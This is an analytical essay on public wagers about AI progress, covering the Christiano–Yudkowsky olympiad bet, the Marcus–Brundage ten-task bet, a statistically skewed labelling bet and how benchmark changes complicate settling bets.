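Nobody has published how many hours the labelling bet took, so they can only be estimated roughly. If each of the four bettors spent two hours a week on it for 45 weeks, that would be 90 hours. To judge the result, each would also do about 180 readings of papers, which adds 30 hours at ten minutes a reading. At the $50 an hour assumed for Ingrid and Dev, each bettor would have put in $6,000 worth of time, with no stake to win.

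In return, each became one of six authors on a four-page article and got some ideas for side projects. A doctoral student might consider that fair. An established researcher could probably get more credit by putting 120 hours into an ordinary paper, so this obstacle seems real.

But the months of drafting don't explain very well why so few people wrote in. The editors asked newcomers for an afternoon's work, and a researcher who didn't know how long the earlier bets had taken had no reason to fear losing a year. The drafting time better explains why people might give up halfway. Lack of credit could have put researchers off from the start, since even an afternoon is too much for something they don't value.

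Academic credit isn't always necessary, however. The two people who accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's offer earned none. They took terms that somebody else had already written, and they were among readers who thought a bet was worth making.

### Objections to betting itself

Some people don't want to gamble, whether for religious reasons, because they have seen what it does to others, or because they find it distasteful to win money from a colleague. One reader of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer went through all seven milestones and predicted that none would be reached by 2026, which turned out to be too pessimistic. When another reader immediately offered him a bet at 3 to 1, he declined with thanks, saying he wasn't interested in betting money. He can't have declined for lack of a clear proposition, because he had already made seven precise predictions in public.

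The usual response to people who object to betting is to send the winnings to charity, as Long Bets does. This helps those who object to profiting from a bet, but not those who object to gambling itself. It also requires each side to accept that its money may go to a cause the other has chosen.

Unequal wealth is a more practical reason to decline. A stake of $1,000 might be half of a student's savings but trivial to a professor, so the student would need to be much surer of winning to accept the same odds. If she declines, she may look less confident than the professor when she is only poorer. Donating the winnings doesn't solve this, because the loser still has to pay.

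Nominal stakes solve this problem, since almost anyone can risk $10. But as Abramovitch complained, so can someone who is bluffing. Small bets are therefore a poor test of whether people believe what they say, though they still work well as a public record because they fix a date, a claim and two names. They aren't necessarily quick to arrange, either. In July 2026, two forum users who wanted to bet $20 for charity on Anthropic's revenue were still working out the details by email.

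A sceptic may also decline because a single bet proves little. A long record proves more, as Caplan argues, but someone considering their first bet risks the full embarrassment of losing in exchange for a small part of that record. And where people admire betting, an offer to bet may partly reflect a wish to be admired.

### Which reasons clearer propositions could remove

A clear, ready-made proposition would help most by saving time. If someone else has already settled the deadline, the source of evidence and how to handle awkward cases, two people who disagree can arrange a bet in an evening.

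Whoever drafts a vague proposition may know a reading of it that favours their side, and a challenger is right to worry about this form of adverse selection. If a neutral person writes the terms, neither bettor has this advantage.

More precise wording can't remove one bettor's inside knowledge about the event, and may make it a bigger risk to the other bettor. An employee may well have seen whether an unreleased model scores above 90% on a named test, whereas nobody has secretly seen whether AI "will transform science". Precision also increases the reputational risk, because someone who loses a bet on exact terms can't claim afterwards that a vague prediction nearly came true or meant something else. It doesn't change people's dislike of gambling or the differences in their wealth.

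Clarifying a proposition can also remove the disagreement. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) models two people who share a prior, know what kind of information each might have, and discuss whether a proposed bet is acceptable. The discussion reveals enough of their private information that they no longer want to bet. Real people rarely meet those conditions fully, but Welty and colleagues found that writing a bet often changed the bettors' positions. Some pairs who start from a well-drafted proposition will therefore end up agreeing, which will look like a failure if success is measured by the number of published bets.

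## Do bettors need concrete propositions?

The AI Bookie's editors concluded that researchers would bet more if somebody gave them concrete propositions to bet on. They argued that researchers hold general opinions, for instance that people overrate AI, but a bet needs a narrower proposition to which two people give different probabilities. Turning an opinion into such a proposition takes a skill that, according to Welty and colleagues, scientists aren't taught.

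Everything before the last step seems right. But "supplying propositions" can mean several things, and the editors didn't keep them apart. When they started *The AI Bookie* in 2018, they wanted to help researchers write predictions that others could judge without ambiguity. In 2021 they wrote about the difficulty of finding "true disagreement", while the abstract of the same article mentions only ideas. These are separate claims:

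- People need ideas. They would bet if someone suggested a topic.
- People need precise terms. They have a topic, but can't turn it into a statement that a third person could judge.
- People need a proposition they disagree about. A clear statement is no use to two people who both give it 70%.

Topics are by far the easiest thing to supply. Anyone can think of twenty in an afternoon, but many will be useless because nearly everybody takes the same side. If 90% of a field would answer yes to a question, two researchers from that field who volunteer to bet on it will be on opposite sides only 18% of the time, compared with half the time if the field is evenly split.

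### Horvitz's predictions

Horvitz's predictions had dates and were fairly specific, so bettors had more than general ideas to bet on. Welty and colleagues count ten predictions, but the column printed seven in 2019. If only seven were on offer, the lack of challengers is even less surprising. On Long Bets, 12% of predictions find a challenger, and at that rate there is about a 41% chance that none of the seven would.

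None of the predictions came with odds, so a challenger would in effect have bet at even odds. As with the dishwashing robot, that ruled out anyone who thought the event less likely than Horvitz did but still more likely than not. An experienced researcher who publishes predictions about his own field will probably choose some that most of his colleagues also consider likely, so few readers may have had a reason to bet.

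The wording could also have caused trouble. One prediction was about a drive across the United States "without human intervention". Someone might sit behind the wheel the whole way without touching it, or plug in the charger at every stop. A remote operator might tell the car which lane to use at some roadworks. In any of these cases, people who agreed on what had happened could still disagree about who had won the bet. Ingrid and Dev had the same problem with the stuck pan, and solved it by ruling out remote control of any kind.

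Horvitz's predictions therefore count against the claim that people only need ideas. They are much weaker evidence about the other two claims, because readers may have agreed with him, disliked the terms or never considered betting. The editors could have learned more by asking readers for a probability on each prediction. If most had answered 80%, better wording would not have led to more bets.

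### The seed bets, five years on

The five seed bets were less precise than Horvitz's predictions. Four of the bets have passed their deadlines, counting from the date of the web edition, and the published wording alone is not enough to settle any of them.

| Seed bet | Due | A reading that helps the claim | A reading that hurts it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fifth sentence prediction | 2023 | Write a sentence that fits the first four | Write the sentence the author wrote |
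| Big models | 2024 | Count environmental damage, and compare with a small model on one task | Count only whether companies still want to pay |
| AI bias | 2026 | One kind of bias becomes small in one task | No group has a higher error rate than any other |
| Emotion recognition | 2026 | Match what human raters say about recorded clips | Know what people actually feel in daily life |
| Fake news | 2030 | Catch false stories like those already known | Catch new ones, and tell lies from honest mistakes |

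The claim about the fifth sentence comes closest to having an answer, but it can be read in two ways. Chatbots could easily write a sensible continuation by 2023, but producing the author's own sentence may be impossible for anyone. If a story could continue in a thousand equally likely ways, even a perfect predictor would be right only once in a thousand attempts. The two readings give opposite winners, and two people could have bet against each other with different readings in mind.

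The claim about big models was that they would prove too expensive for what they gained on "specified problem(s)", but the editors hadn't specified any. It also isn't clear who has to find the models too expensive. Companies kept building them after 2024, so they evidently thought the money well spent. But a company doesn't bear all the environmental harm its models cause, and someone who counts that harm could judge the same models too expensive.

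The bias claim is hard to bet on because "solved" is unclear. Suppose a facial recognition system fails on 0.1% of the people in one group and 0.3% of those in another. One bettor would call the problem solved because both error rates are tiny, while the other would object that the system fails three times as often for the second group. The claim also covers only "some subset" of biases in one area, so its supporters could pick the easiest case and ignore the rest.

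A bet on emotion recognition needs a correct answer to score the machine against. If the correct answer is what most human raters say, a machine can do well by copying their mistakes. If it is what the person in the video reports feeling, the human raters may do badly, and the machine could match them without being much good. The bettors would also have to decide whether to compare the machine with an average person or an unusually perceptive one.

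The prediction about fake news has a deadline of 2030, but sensible bettors would still want to define "reliable" now. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 99% of false stories and 99% of true ones, and one story in a hundred is false. Half the stories it flags as false will be true. A newspaper whose true stories were flagged would probably not call the detector reliable.

Welty and colleagues did propose a general way to judge questions like these, which was to count the papers at major AI conferences that support each side and use the proportion as a measure of what the research community thinks. This would usually produce a verdict, but it might be a poor one. The editors themselves complain that AI researchers publish almost only positive results, so a count of papers on emotion recognition would probably favour the machines. On bias, the count might favour those who think the problem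 is unsolved, because researchers who consider it solved have little reason to keep writing about it.

The editors left the seed bets vague deliberately, offering them as drafts that they expected bettors to tighten. Bettors therefore had to work out the terms and find something to disagree about. The editors chose the five bets as "topics of current activity", but researchers can work actively on a topic without disagreeing much about where it is going.

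### Two people who went looking for a bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed about how it would develop. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress that would transform the economy along the way. Yudkowsky thought a sudden advance might end the world while economic growth still looked ordinary. In autumn 2021, they spent several conversations trying to find something to bet on, with help from Ajeya Cotra, another researcher. *More Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI Progress* (2021), a transcript of their online discussion, records much of the search.

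Christiano had offered to bet on almost anything. He said he was frustrated by Yudkowsky's repeated claims that reality surprises people who think like Christiano. In his view, anyone who calls a way of reasoning worthless in practice should be able to name a prediction it gets wrong. Yudkowsky replied that a bet required an actual disagreement, so he couldn't just look up something that good forecasters were very confident about and demand that Christiano bet against it.

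Cotra then suggested choosing a basket of performance measures and having Yudkowsky bet that more than a certain number of them would rise above their past trends within two or three years. If choosing the measures was too much work, she thought they could get somebody to do it. This was very close to the help that the AI Bookie's editors were offering, but it didn't lead to a bet. Yudkowsky expected that he and Christiano would look at the recent data, arrive at nearly the same numbers, and each insist that the numbers came from his own theory.

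He also noticed that he was more inclined to expect a trend to continue if it could be measured with a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, partly because researchers tune their systems to the tests. He expected people's own sense of how intelligent a system is to be harder to fool, but also much harder to measure. So he was least likely to disagree with Christiano about the quantities that were easiest to bet on. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to produce bets by making propositions more precise, because the added precision may remove the disagreement.

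Something similar happened when they discussed a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that the proof would come before the world economy was growing by a sustained 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was above 90%. But Yudkowsky was mostly confident that no such growth would come before the world ended. He put the chance of the proof itself at about 65% if AI developed slowly and 40% if everything happened within five years. He also worried that growth might reach 7% for reasons unrelated to AI. Most of the apparent disagreement was therefore about the economy, and Yudkowsky expected that if he was right about the economy, the world would have ended and nobody could pay him.

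They got furthest with a question about inventions. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever new idea helped more than spending four times as much on computing. Yudkowsky thought he would very probably win a bet on that, and asked about the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. Christiano doubted that it would have passed the test, but then he checked the original paper and found an improvement equivalent to about 100 times the computing on English–German translation and about 10 times on English–French. He admitted that this counted against his view, but said he didn't expect any more improvements that large as the field became more crowded, while Yudkowsky still expected them.

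That gave them a disagreement about a number, so Yudkowsky applied it to an imaginary case. In 2023 the AI company DeepMind releases a superb translation program, with a graph showing that it needed a twelfth of the computing used by earlier methods. Even this invented case had complications. The graph compared the program with a competitor from the year before. Christiano wanted to know how good Google's translator was by then, and whether anyone had worked seriously on translating long texts. Yudkowsky doubted that a company would publish such figures for an expensive model. They ended the conversation without a bet.

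### Why they found so little

Yudkowsky and Christiano explained the difficulty differently. Yudkowsky thought the main problem was that each of them believed his own theory fitted the present world. When each asked the other for a bold prediction about the next few years, both were disappointed. Yudkowsky thought going straight to a bet was too ambitious, and wanted to start from their different pictures of the final days before advanced AI and work backwards.

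Christiano thought there was a big disagreement about what to expect from AI before then. He blamed the details, such as which fields were crowded enough to make a large improvement surprising, and how to compare a new system with an old one.

The discussion supports Yudkowsky on benchmarks, where the two would have started from the same graphs, and Christiano on inventions, where they disagreed but couldn't find a measurement that both would trust and a company would publish. A list of ideas wouldn't have solved either problem, because they and Cotra already had plenty.

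Other people have since argued about whether Yudkowsky really wanted to bet. One defender says Yudkowsky claims to know roughly where AI will end up but not how it will get there, and that he was willing to bet against a whole set of Christiano's predictions. A critic replied that Christiano would then have had to do all the predicting, while Yudkowsky judged the results by a private standard. The objection is reasonable, but the two could have met it by having Christiano give a probability for each prediction and Yudkowsky take the other side at those odds.

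### The bet they made

In November 2021 they finally found a proposition, which somebody else had already written. The IMO Grand Challenge is to build an AI that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six problems for school students. Yudkowsky had said he wouldn't be surprised if an AI managed it in 2024. Somebody in the discussion pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus gave this only about an 8% chance of happening by 2025, and that it would make a good bet because the rules already existed. Yudkowsky said his own probability was at least 16%.

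Christiano began at 4%. Then he looked through ten past olympiads and found two that he could imagine a machine passing and four that seemed tough but possible. He had underestimated how often four correct answers were enough for gold, and an AI would have four chances, from 2022 to 2025. After an evening with the problems, he doubled his estimate to 8%, which cut the ratio between the two men's estimates from four to two before they had settled the terms.

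In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) published the terms and tried to say in advance what each result would mean. The stake was credibility, and no money seems to have been involved. Christiano put the chance of an AI gold medal at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16%. A gold medal was therefore twice as likely on Yudkowsky's figure, which Christiano called one bit of credit. If there was no gold medal, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because that result was just 1.1 times as likely on his figure. A bystander who began by thinking each man equally likely to have the better estimate should be 67% confident that Yudkowsky's was better after a gold medal, but only 52% confident that Christiano's was better without one.

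Readers objected that even these changes were too large for a question neither man had thought much about. Christiano largely agreed. He described the bet as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and expected the result to be "mostly noise". Few people had invested in programs that prove theorems, so a breakthrough there would be little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, which was closer to what he and Yudkowsky had been arguing about. He said plenty of other questions did bear on that, but they couldn't find one they disagreed on.

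Yet he also said that a gold medal would change his mind about AI quite a lot. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a *hard takeoff*, an abrupt jump to far more powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. Such large changes would make little sense if the result were only noise, so he probably meant that it would tell him something about AI but very little about whose general way of thinking to trust.

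### Gold in 2025

Yudkowsky won. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal-level results. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), only Google had officially entered, and the olympiad certified its result. OpenAI had tested its own model on the problems. In the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, an OpenAI researcher said the model had worked under the rules for human contestants, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet.

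One commenter on Christiano's post thought that OpenAI's announcement didn't yet meet the bet's standards. Another later reported that *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, had resolved to yes, with Christiano confirming. Under the market's rules, it was enough for either bettor to acknowledge that an AI had succeeded.

Even this bet had an unclear deadline, which Christiano described as the largest confusion in a comment on the Manifold market. Yudkowsky had talked about the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's version required an AI built before that summer's olympiad. If a company had built the first capable system in October 2025, both men could have claimed to be right. The results came in July, so they never had to decide which deadline applied.

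Observers agreed that the systems had earned gold medals but disagreed about what this meant. Both systems solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and missed the hardest one. (Christiano had given less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, so he did better on that prediction.) Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the five were all significantly easier than the hardest problem that AlphaProof, an earlier Google system, had solved, and required no new abilities. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025). Prediction market prices had implied that a gold medal was unlikely that year, and he was struck that general-purpose language models had won one without tools.

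Epoch AI's argument fits Christiano's warning that winning gold would depend partly on how hard the problems happened to be. But Mowshowitz also has a good point, because the bet depended only on whether an AI won gold, not on what kind of AI it was. A specialised theorem prover would also have won the bet for Yudkowsky, but it would have suggested something quite different about the future.

### One proposition, several bets

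The olympiad is the best evidence that concrete propositions help people bet. Barnett and Besiroglu included the same challenge among their seven milestones. In May 2023 a forum user bet Michael Vassar $500 that an AI would win gold by 2026 (azsantosk, 2023, *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*). They arranged the bet on Twitter and took most of their conditions from a Metaculus question. Mowshowitz agreed to adjudicate if they couldn't agree on the result.

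The olympiad already had a date, a marking scheme and a threshold for gold, so none of these people had to invent a test of mathematical ability. They only had to adapt the rules, which is much quicker than deciding what would count as solving bias. The original challenge required the winning AI to be open source, so that anyone could download it. Yudkowsky thought this was a foolish obstacle and Christiano didn't care about it, so they dropped it. Azsantosk and Vassar did the same.

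But a good proposition was useful to these bettors because they already disagreed about something. Horvitz's readers and the people who saw the seed bets had to find out whether they disagreed with anyone. Christiano made that easier by publishing a number. Readers could tell at once whether 8% seemed wrong, but they couldn't tell how confident Horvitz was in his predictions.

Several readers thought Christiano's number was wrong. One said he would take Yudkowsky's side, though probably for different reasons, and another put the chance of gold at 30%. On Manifold, a trader reported pushing the price down from 58% to 40%, which was still far above either man's estimate. The market used play money, which the trader complained would be tied up for years, so the price may not have meant much. Christiano and Yudkowsky had searched for months and ended up eight points apart. The reader who said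 30% was 22 points from Christiano, and so would have been a better opponent for him on this question than Yudkowsky.

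## Writing terms that can be judged

Christiano and Yudkowsky could borrow the olympiad's rules. Most people who disagree about AI have to write their own, and a choice that seems minor during drafting can decide who wins. The labelling bet is a good example because its bettors published both the opinion they started from and the final rule.

### From an opinion to a count of papers

Schaekermann and colleagues had noticed a view among machine-learning researchers that machines would one day stop needing data labelled by people. They first worded their bet as a claim that the field's reliance on such data would decrease within five years. That claim had a deadline, but nobody can measure "reliance", so they bet instead on the percentage of machine-learning papers at three conferences (AAAI, NeurIPS and The Web Conference) that use human-labelled data to train or evaluate a model. Schaekermann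 and Homan took the "decrease" side, betting that the percentage would be lower in 2025 than in 2020.

They then had trouble defining "human labeled". They had first imagined trained researchers, or online workers paid by the task, marking examples one at a time. But people also produce useful data without knowing it, when they click on a search result or solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Medical data was also hard to classify. A doctor who diagnoses cancer is clearly labeling. With high blood pressure, somebody may write down the reading, but the diagnosis follows from the numbers, and a drugstore machine can take the reading with only the patient present.

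The bettors relied on readers' judgment instead of writing a definition. One reader from each side would answer yes or no for each of 60 papers drawn at random from each conference each year. If the readers disagreed, they would talk it over, and the column's editors would adjudicate. Papers without a consensus would be thrown out. According to the journal version in *The AI Bookie*, both sides accepted these criteria.

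Having an opponent read every paper is a good safeguard only if hard cases are rare, and by 2025 they probably weren't. Researchers now often have one language model grade another's answers. The grading model learned partly from human ratings, so it's unclear whether a paper that relies on it counts as using human-labelled data. The share of papers using such data in 2025 could be very high if these papers count, and could have fallen a long way if they don't.

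Excluding disputed papers doesn't solve this. Suppose that 90 of the 180 papers from 2020 used human labels, and that the 2025 sample has 70 clear yeses, 60 clear noes and 50 disputed papers. Without the disputed papers, the share using human labels rises from 50% to 54%. If they all count as noes, it falls to 39% and the "decrease" side wins. The editors would have had to rule on many of these papers, and one of the three editors, Paritosh, was betting against a decrease.

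### What the statistical test did to the odds

A lower percentage in 2025 was not enough for Schaekermann and Homan to win. The fall also had to pass a one-sided two-proportion z-test at the 5% level, and otherwise their opponents won. Such a test checks whether a fall this large would turn up by luck less than 5% of the time if nothing had really changed. With *n* papers from each year, observed shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their average *p̄*, the statistic is

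*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*),

and it has to exceed 1.645. With 180 papers a year and shares near 50%, the denominator is about 5.3 percentage points, so the observed share has to fall by about 8.7 points. If 90 papers used human labels in 2020, no more than 74 could do so in 2025.

The sample won't match the true share exactly, so even a real decrease could easily fail the test.

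| True fall, from 50% | Chance that the "decrease" side wins |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5% |
| 5 points | 24% |
| 10 points | 60% |
| 15 points | 89% |

If the true share fell by 5 points, Schaekermann and Homan would have been right about the proposition but would still have lost the bet about three times in four. If the bettors had simply compared the two counts, Schaekermann and Homan would have won about four times in five with the same fall.

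The test therefore made a seemingly even bet very uneven. Suppose a reader has no idea which way the share will move and thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the true change will be no more than 10 points either way. That reader should give the "decrease" side only about a 22% chance of winning, so fair odds would have been about 3.5 to 1 against that side, but the bet seems to have set no odds.

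Researchers would naturally choose this test, because a scientist who claims an effect is supposed to rule out luck first, and missing a small effect is usually the lesser mistake. But in a bet, either mistake gives the win to the wrong side. Aroyo and Paritosh had argued that reliance on labels would increase, yet they also won if it stayed the same or fell slightly. It would have been fairer to compare the counts and cancel the bet if they were equal.

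The bettors could also have kept the test and read more papers. To give the "decrease" side an 80% chance of winning after a true fall of 5 points, they would have needed about 1,230 papers a year. With two readers for each paper and ten minutes a reading, the two years would have taken 820 hours. They planned to take a sample every year to see the trend, but only the 2020 and 2025 samples affected the verdict. Testing a trend line through all six samples would have lowered the required fall only to about 7 points.

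### Whether the measure fits the dispute

Counting papers also changed what the bet was about. A paper that reuses a collection of photographs labelled ten years earlier counts as much as one that uses a million newly purchased labels, and a company that employs thousands of labellers but publishes nothing doesn't count at all. Yet much of the bettors' argument was about industry. Aroyo and Paritosh's example was search engines, and the engineers who build them may never publish a conference paper about their use of human judgements.

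Including evaluation in the bet's terms probably made the largest difference. Someone might expect machines to learn from far fewer labels but also expect researchers to keep checking the results against human answers. Each paper that did this checking would count as a yes, so that person would lose the bet despite being right about training.

Still, the count relied on papers that anyone can read. The voice-interface bet in *The AI Bookie* had no such public source. Its bettors agreed to use the number of minutes people spend talking to their devices, per device, but nobody seems to collect that figure. Companies that sell voice assistants may know it for their own products, but they have little reason to publish it, and the bettors would have needed figures from all of them.

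Dividing by the number of devices could also have given the wrong answer. Suppose someone talks to her phone for 20 minutes a day. She then buys a speaker, a watch and a car that also take spoken commands, and talks to the four devices for a total of 40 minutes a day. Her use of voice has doubled, but the measure has fallen from 20 minutes per device to 10.

### Ten tasks and a panel of judges

Bettors who don't trust any one measure can list several tasks and let judges decide. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage published a bet of this kind in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

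| Level | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; follow a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
| The most accomplished people | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make discoveries worthy of a Nobel; turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check |

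If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Both have promised to donate their own sum whatever happens, so the bet decides only who picks the charities. At these odds, Brundage should be at least 91% sure of winning. Three of the tasks require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. He can miss only two tasks, so AI must do at least one of these three for him to win. In a January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance.

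The two men will choose the judges together and give them broad discretion. A task counts if AI could do it for a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if no company has tried. This is fair to Brundage, because building a machine that writes obituaries may not be profitable. But the judges might have to guess the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

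Commenters on Marcus and Brundage's post soon found gaps in the terms. One noted that the terms require only one legal brief without invented cases, which might be a fluke. Another pointed out that a compiler is far harder to write than a blogging site, and that 10,000 lines in a compact programming language can express hundreds of times as much logic as 10,000 lines in a wordy one. Someone else asked what a machine should answer when a film is deliberately ambiguous. Marcus replied that he would accept "hard to say" with the considerations on each side, but added that he wasn't a judge.

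The bettors have since clarified some of the terms. The biographies and obituaries should match those in *The New York Times* in length and quality. The proof task originally covered "arbitrary" proofs, but after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, the bettors softened it to 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. These papers may rely only on results already in computer-checked libraries, or on a limited number of extra pages, and the bettors haven't announced the limit. The requirement is still severe because the system has to succeed on all 20 papers, and one that could handle 95% of such papers would pass only about 36% of the time.

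In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus reported that no system had solved "more than 4 (or maybe any)" of the tasks by the end of 2025. He had forecast a maximum of four, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, so he could count himself right without settling the exact number. But Marcus helped write the tasks, and if he can't say whether the score is zero or four, the judges may struggle too. No later count by either bettor has turned up, and AI has improved a lot since then.

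The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted on the wiki page *Miles Brundage*, thought that Brundage had let Marcus off too easily. In his view, Marcus suggests in public that current AI is mostly hype, while the bet is about prize-winning work. Alexander worried that an AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery but not quite write the Pulitzer-quality book, and that Marcus would then claim victory over the optimists. The example isn't quite right, since Brundage could miss the book and one other task and still win. But the objection is sound, because Brundage would lose even if an AI did seven of the ten tasks, which would be astonishing by the standards of 2024.

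### Definitions of general intelligence

Many people would rather bet on artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself, but they don't agree on what it is. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, thinks AGI has already arrived, by which he means an AI agent that could build a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Greg Brockman of OpenAI put the field 70% to 80% of the way to AGI. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who announce its arrival have redefined the term, which used to mean flexible competence in unfamiliar situations.

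Someone can publish a date for an event without defining the event until later. Lee (2026), in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), discusses the latest *State of AI Report*, an annual survey. The last of its nine predictions for the coming year is "AGI 2027", with no definition. The report grades its old predictions, and requires those with several conditions to meet all of them. Of last year's ten, it marked two right, three wrong and five partly right. Bettors would have needed a rule for settling those five, because a normal bet pays everything to one side.

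Bettors can borrow a definition from a forecasting platform, but they also take on its defects. Grilo (2025), in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, tied his $10,000 offer to a Metaculus question on superintelligent AI. In January 2026 a reader, fergusq, complained about Metaculus's separate definition of "weak" general AI. He wrote that a system that clearly wasn't general might meet every condition, which would help people who expect AGI soon. He added that ambiguous wording might keep the question from ever resolving, which would help people who don't expect AGI soon.

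Grilo answered that his bet was only about superintelligence. But the Metaculus question was about how long superintelligence would take to follow weak general AI. As fergusq pointed out, if it was unclear when weak general AI had arrived, the question could be unanswerable even after superintelligence had arrived. Grilo replied that no money would change hands if the question resolved ambiguously, which he considered neutral.

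Cancelling the bet when the verdict is ambiguous is neutral only if ambiguity is about equally likely whoever is right. A challenger who gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving by the deadline expects to gain $2,000 from a bet with $10,000 at stake on each side. If the verdict is ambiguous in 30% of the cases where it arrives, she wins 42% of the time and still loses 40% of the time, so her expected gain drops to $200. Grilo's written offer also pays him if the question hasn't resolved by the end of 2028, so he could win because of a long argument at Metaculus about the wording.

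### Benchmarks that change during a bet

A bet on a benchmark score can still require judgement. In 2026, three of the best-known AI benchmarks turned out to have more than one possible score, or scores that no longer meant much.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules players must work out as they play. When it came out in March, the best models scored below 1%, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Suppose two people had bet that week on whether any model would score above 90% by the end of the year. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's new model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*: 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes the puzzles to the model and returns its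 moves. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The Standard score is probably the better answer, because the foundation uses it to compare models. But if the bet had specified only "the ARC-AGI-3 score", both bettors could have claimed to be right, even if they had named the foundation as the source.

Spending limits cause similar disputes. On Manifold's *Will the ARC Prize Foundation succeed at making a new benchmark*, a trader asked whether a score would count if the system had spent more than the official cap on computing. The market's creator hadn't considered this and decided to ignore the cap after people had traded. The number of attempts also matters. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* counted a result that took the best of 128 half-hour attempts by an AI model, because together they cost less than paying people to do the work.

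FrontierMath, a collection of hundreds of very hard mathematics problems, changed in a different way. In June 2026 its creator, Epoch AI, published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors that affected 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Manifold's *Will any AI model score >80% on Epoch's Frontier Math Benchmark* required a score on the full set that Epoch AI had reported or acknowledged. That market had closed before the correction, but a longer bet with the same seemingly careful wording would have left open which version counted. Whoever settled it would have had to choose between the old version, which marked some correct answers wrong, and a new one introduced after the bettors had set their odds.

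OpenAI no longer supports the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, on which it had competed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the scores no longer measured coding ability well, partly because leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI had also checked 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A programmer who solved every problem correctly, but never in the particular way those tests expected, would have scored about 84%. A bet on a model reaching 90% would therefore partly have been a bet on whether it had memorised the answers.

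A bet on a benchmark may never be settled if companies stop reporting results on it. Bets that depend on private figures carry the same risk. One milestone in Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, reproduced on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, needed a "credible estimate" of the compute a laboratory had used to train one model, and someone outside the laboratory might have had to produce that estimate.

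### A drafting checklist

Most of these problems come from a few omissions that bettors can check for before they sign. Here is how two people might supply the missing terms in a bet that some AI will score at least 95% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2027.

| Item | What the bettors need to settle | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Who will publish the deciding fact, and whether they already publish facts of that kind | The ARC Prize Foundation's verified scores, not a company's announcement |
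| Version | Which edition of the test, with what software, budget and number of attempts | The puzzles, Standard harness and spending limit in force on the day of signing |
| Date | Whether the system must exist, or the result must appear, by the deadline | The foundation publishes the score by 31 December 2027 |
| Edge cases | The awkward outcomes that either side can think of | An unreleased model counts; a score that the foundation withdraws within 30 days does not |
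| Adjudicator | A named person with no stake in the result, and a substitute | Ruth, or somebody she appoints |
| Fallback | What happens if the source disappears, changes or gives no clear answer | If the foundation drops the harness, Ruth chooses the closest test still running; if there is none, both take their stakes back |

Bets are easier to judge when they rely on figures that somebody already publishes for other reasons. Remmelt and Abramovitch chose to measure an AI crash by the revenues of prominent companies, which people could verify, and rejected other measures because those could move without a crash. The writer Freddie deBoer used official statistics in a bet that AI won't transform the American economy by February 2029. But *zeshen's shortform* points out that deBoer loses if any single occupational category in the government's figures loses half its jobs, and that some categories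 are tiny. If there were 800 categories, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of halving for reasons unrelated to AI, he would lose about 55% of the time.

Numerical tolerances can settle edge cases, but someone must be able to check them. Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* describes a system that detects when a chess player touches one piece and then illegally moves another. It should miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations. Evaluators would have to test it on about 300 such violations and see no misses to be 95% confident that it met this standard.

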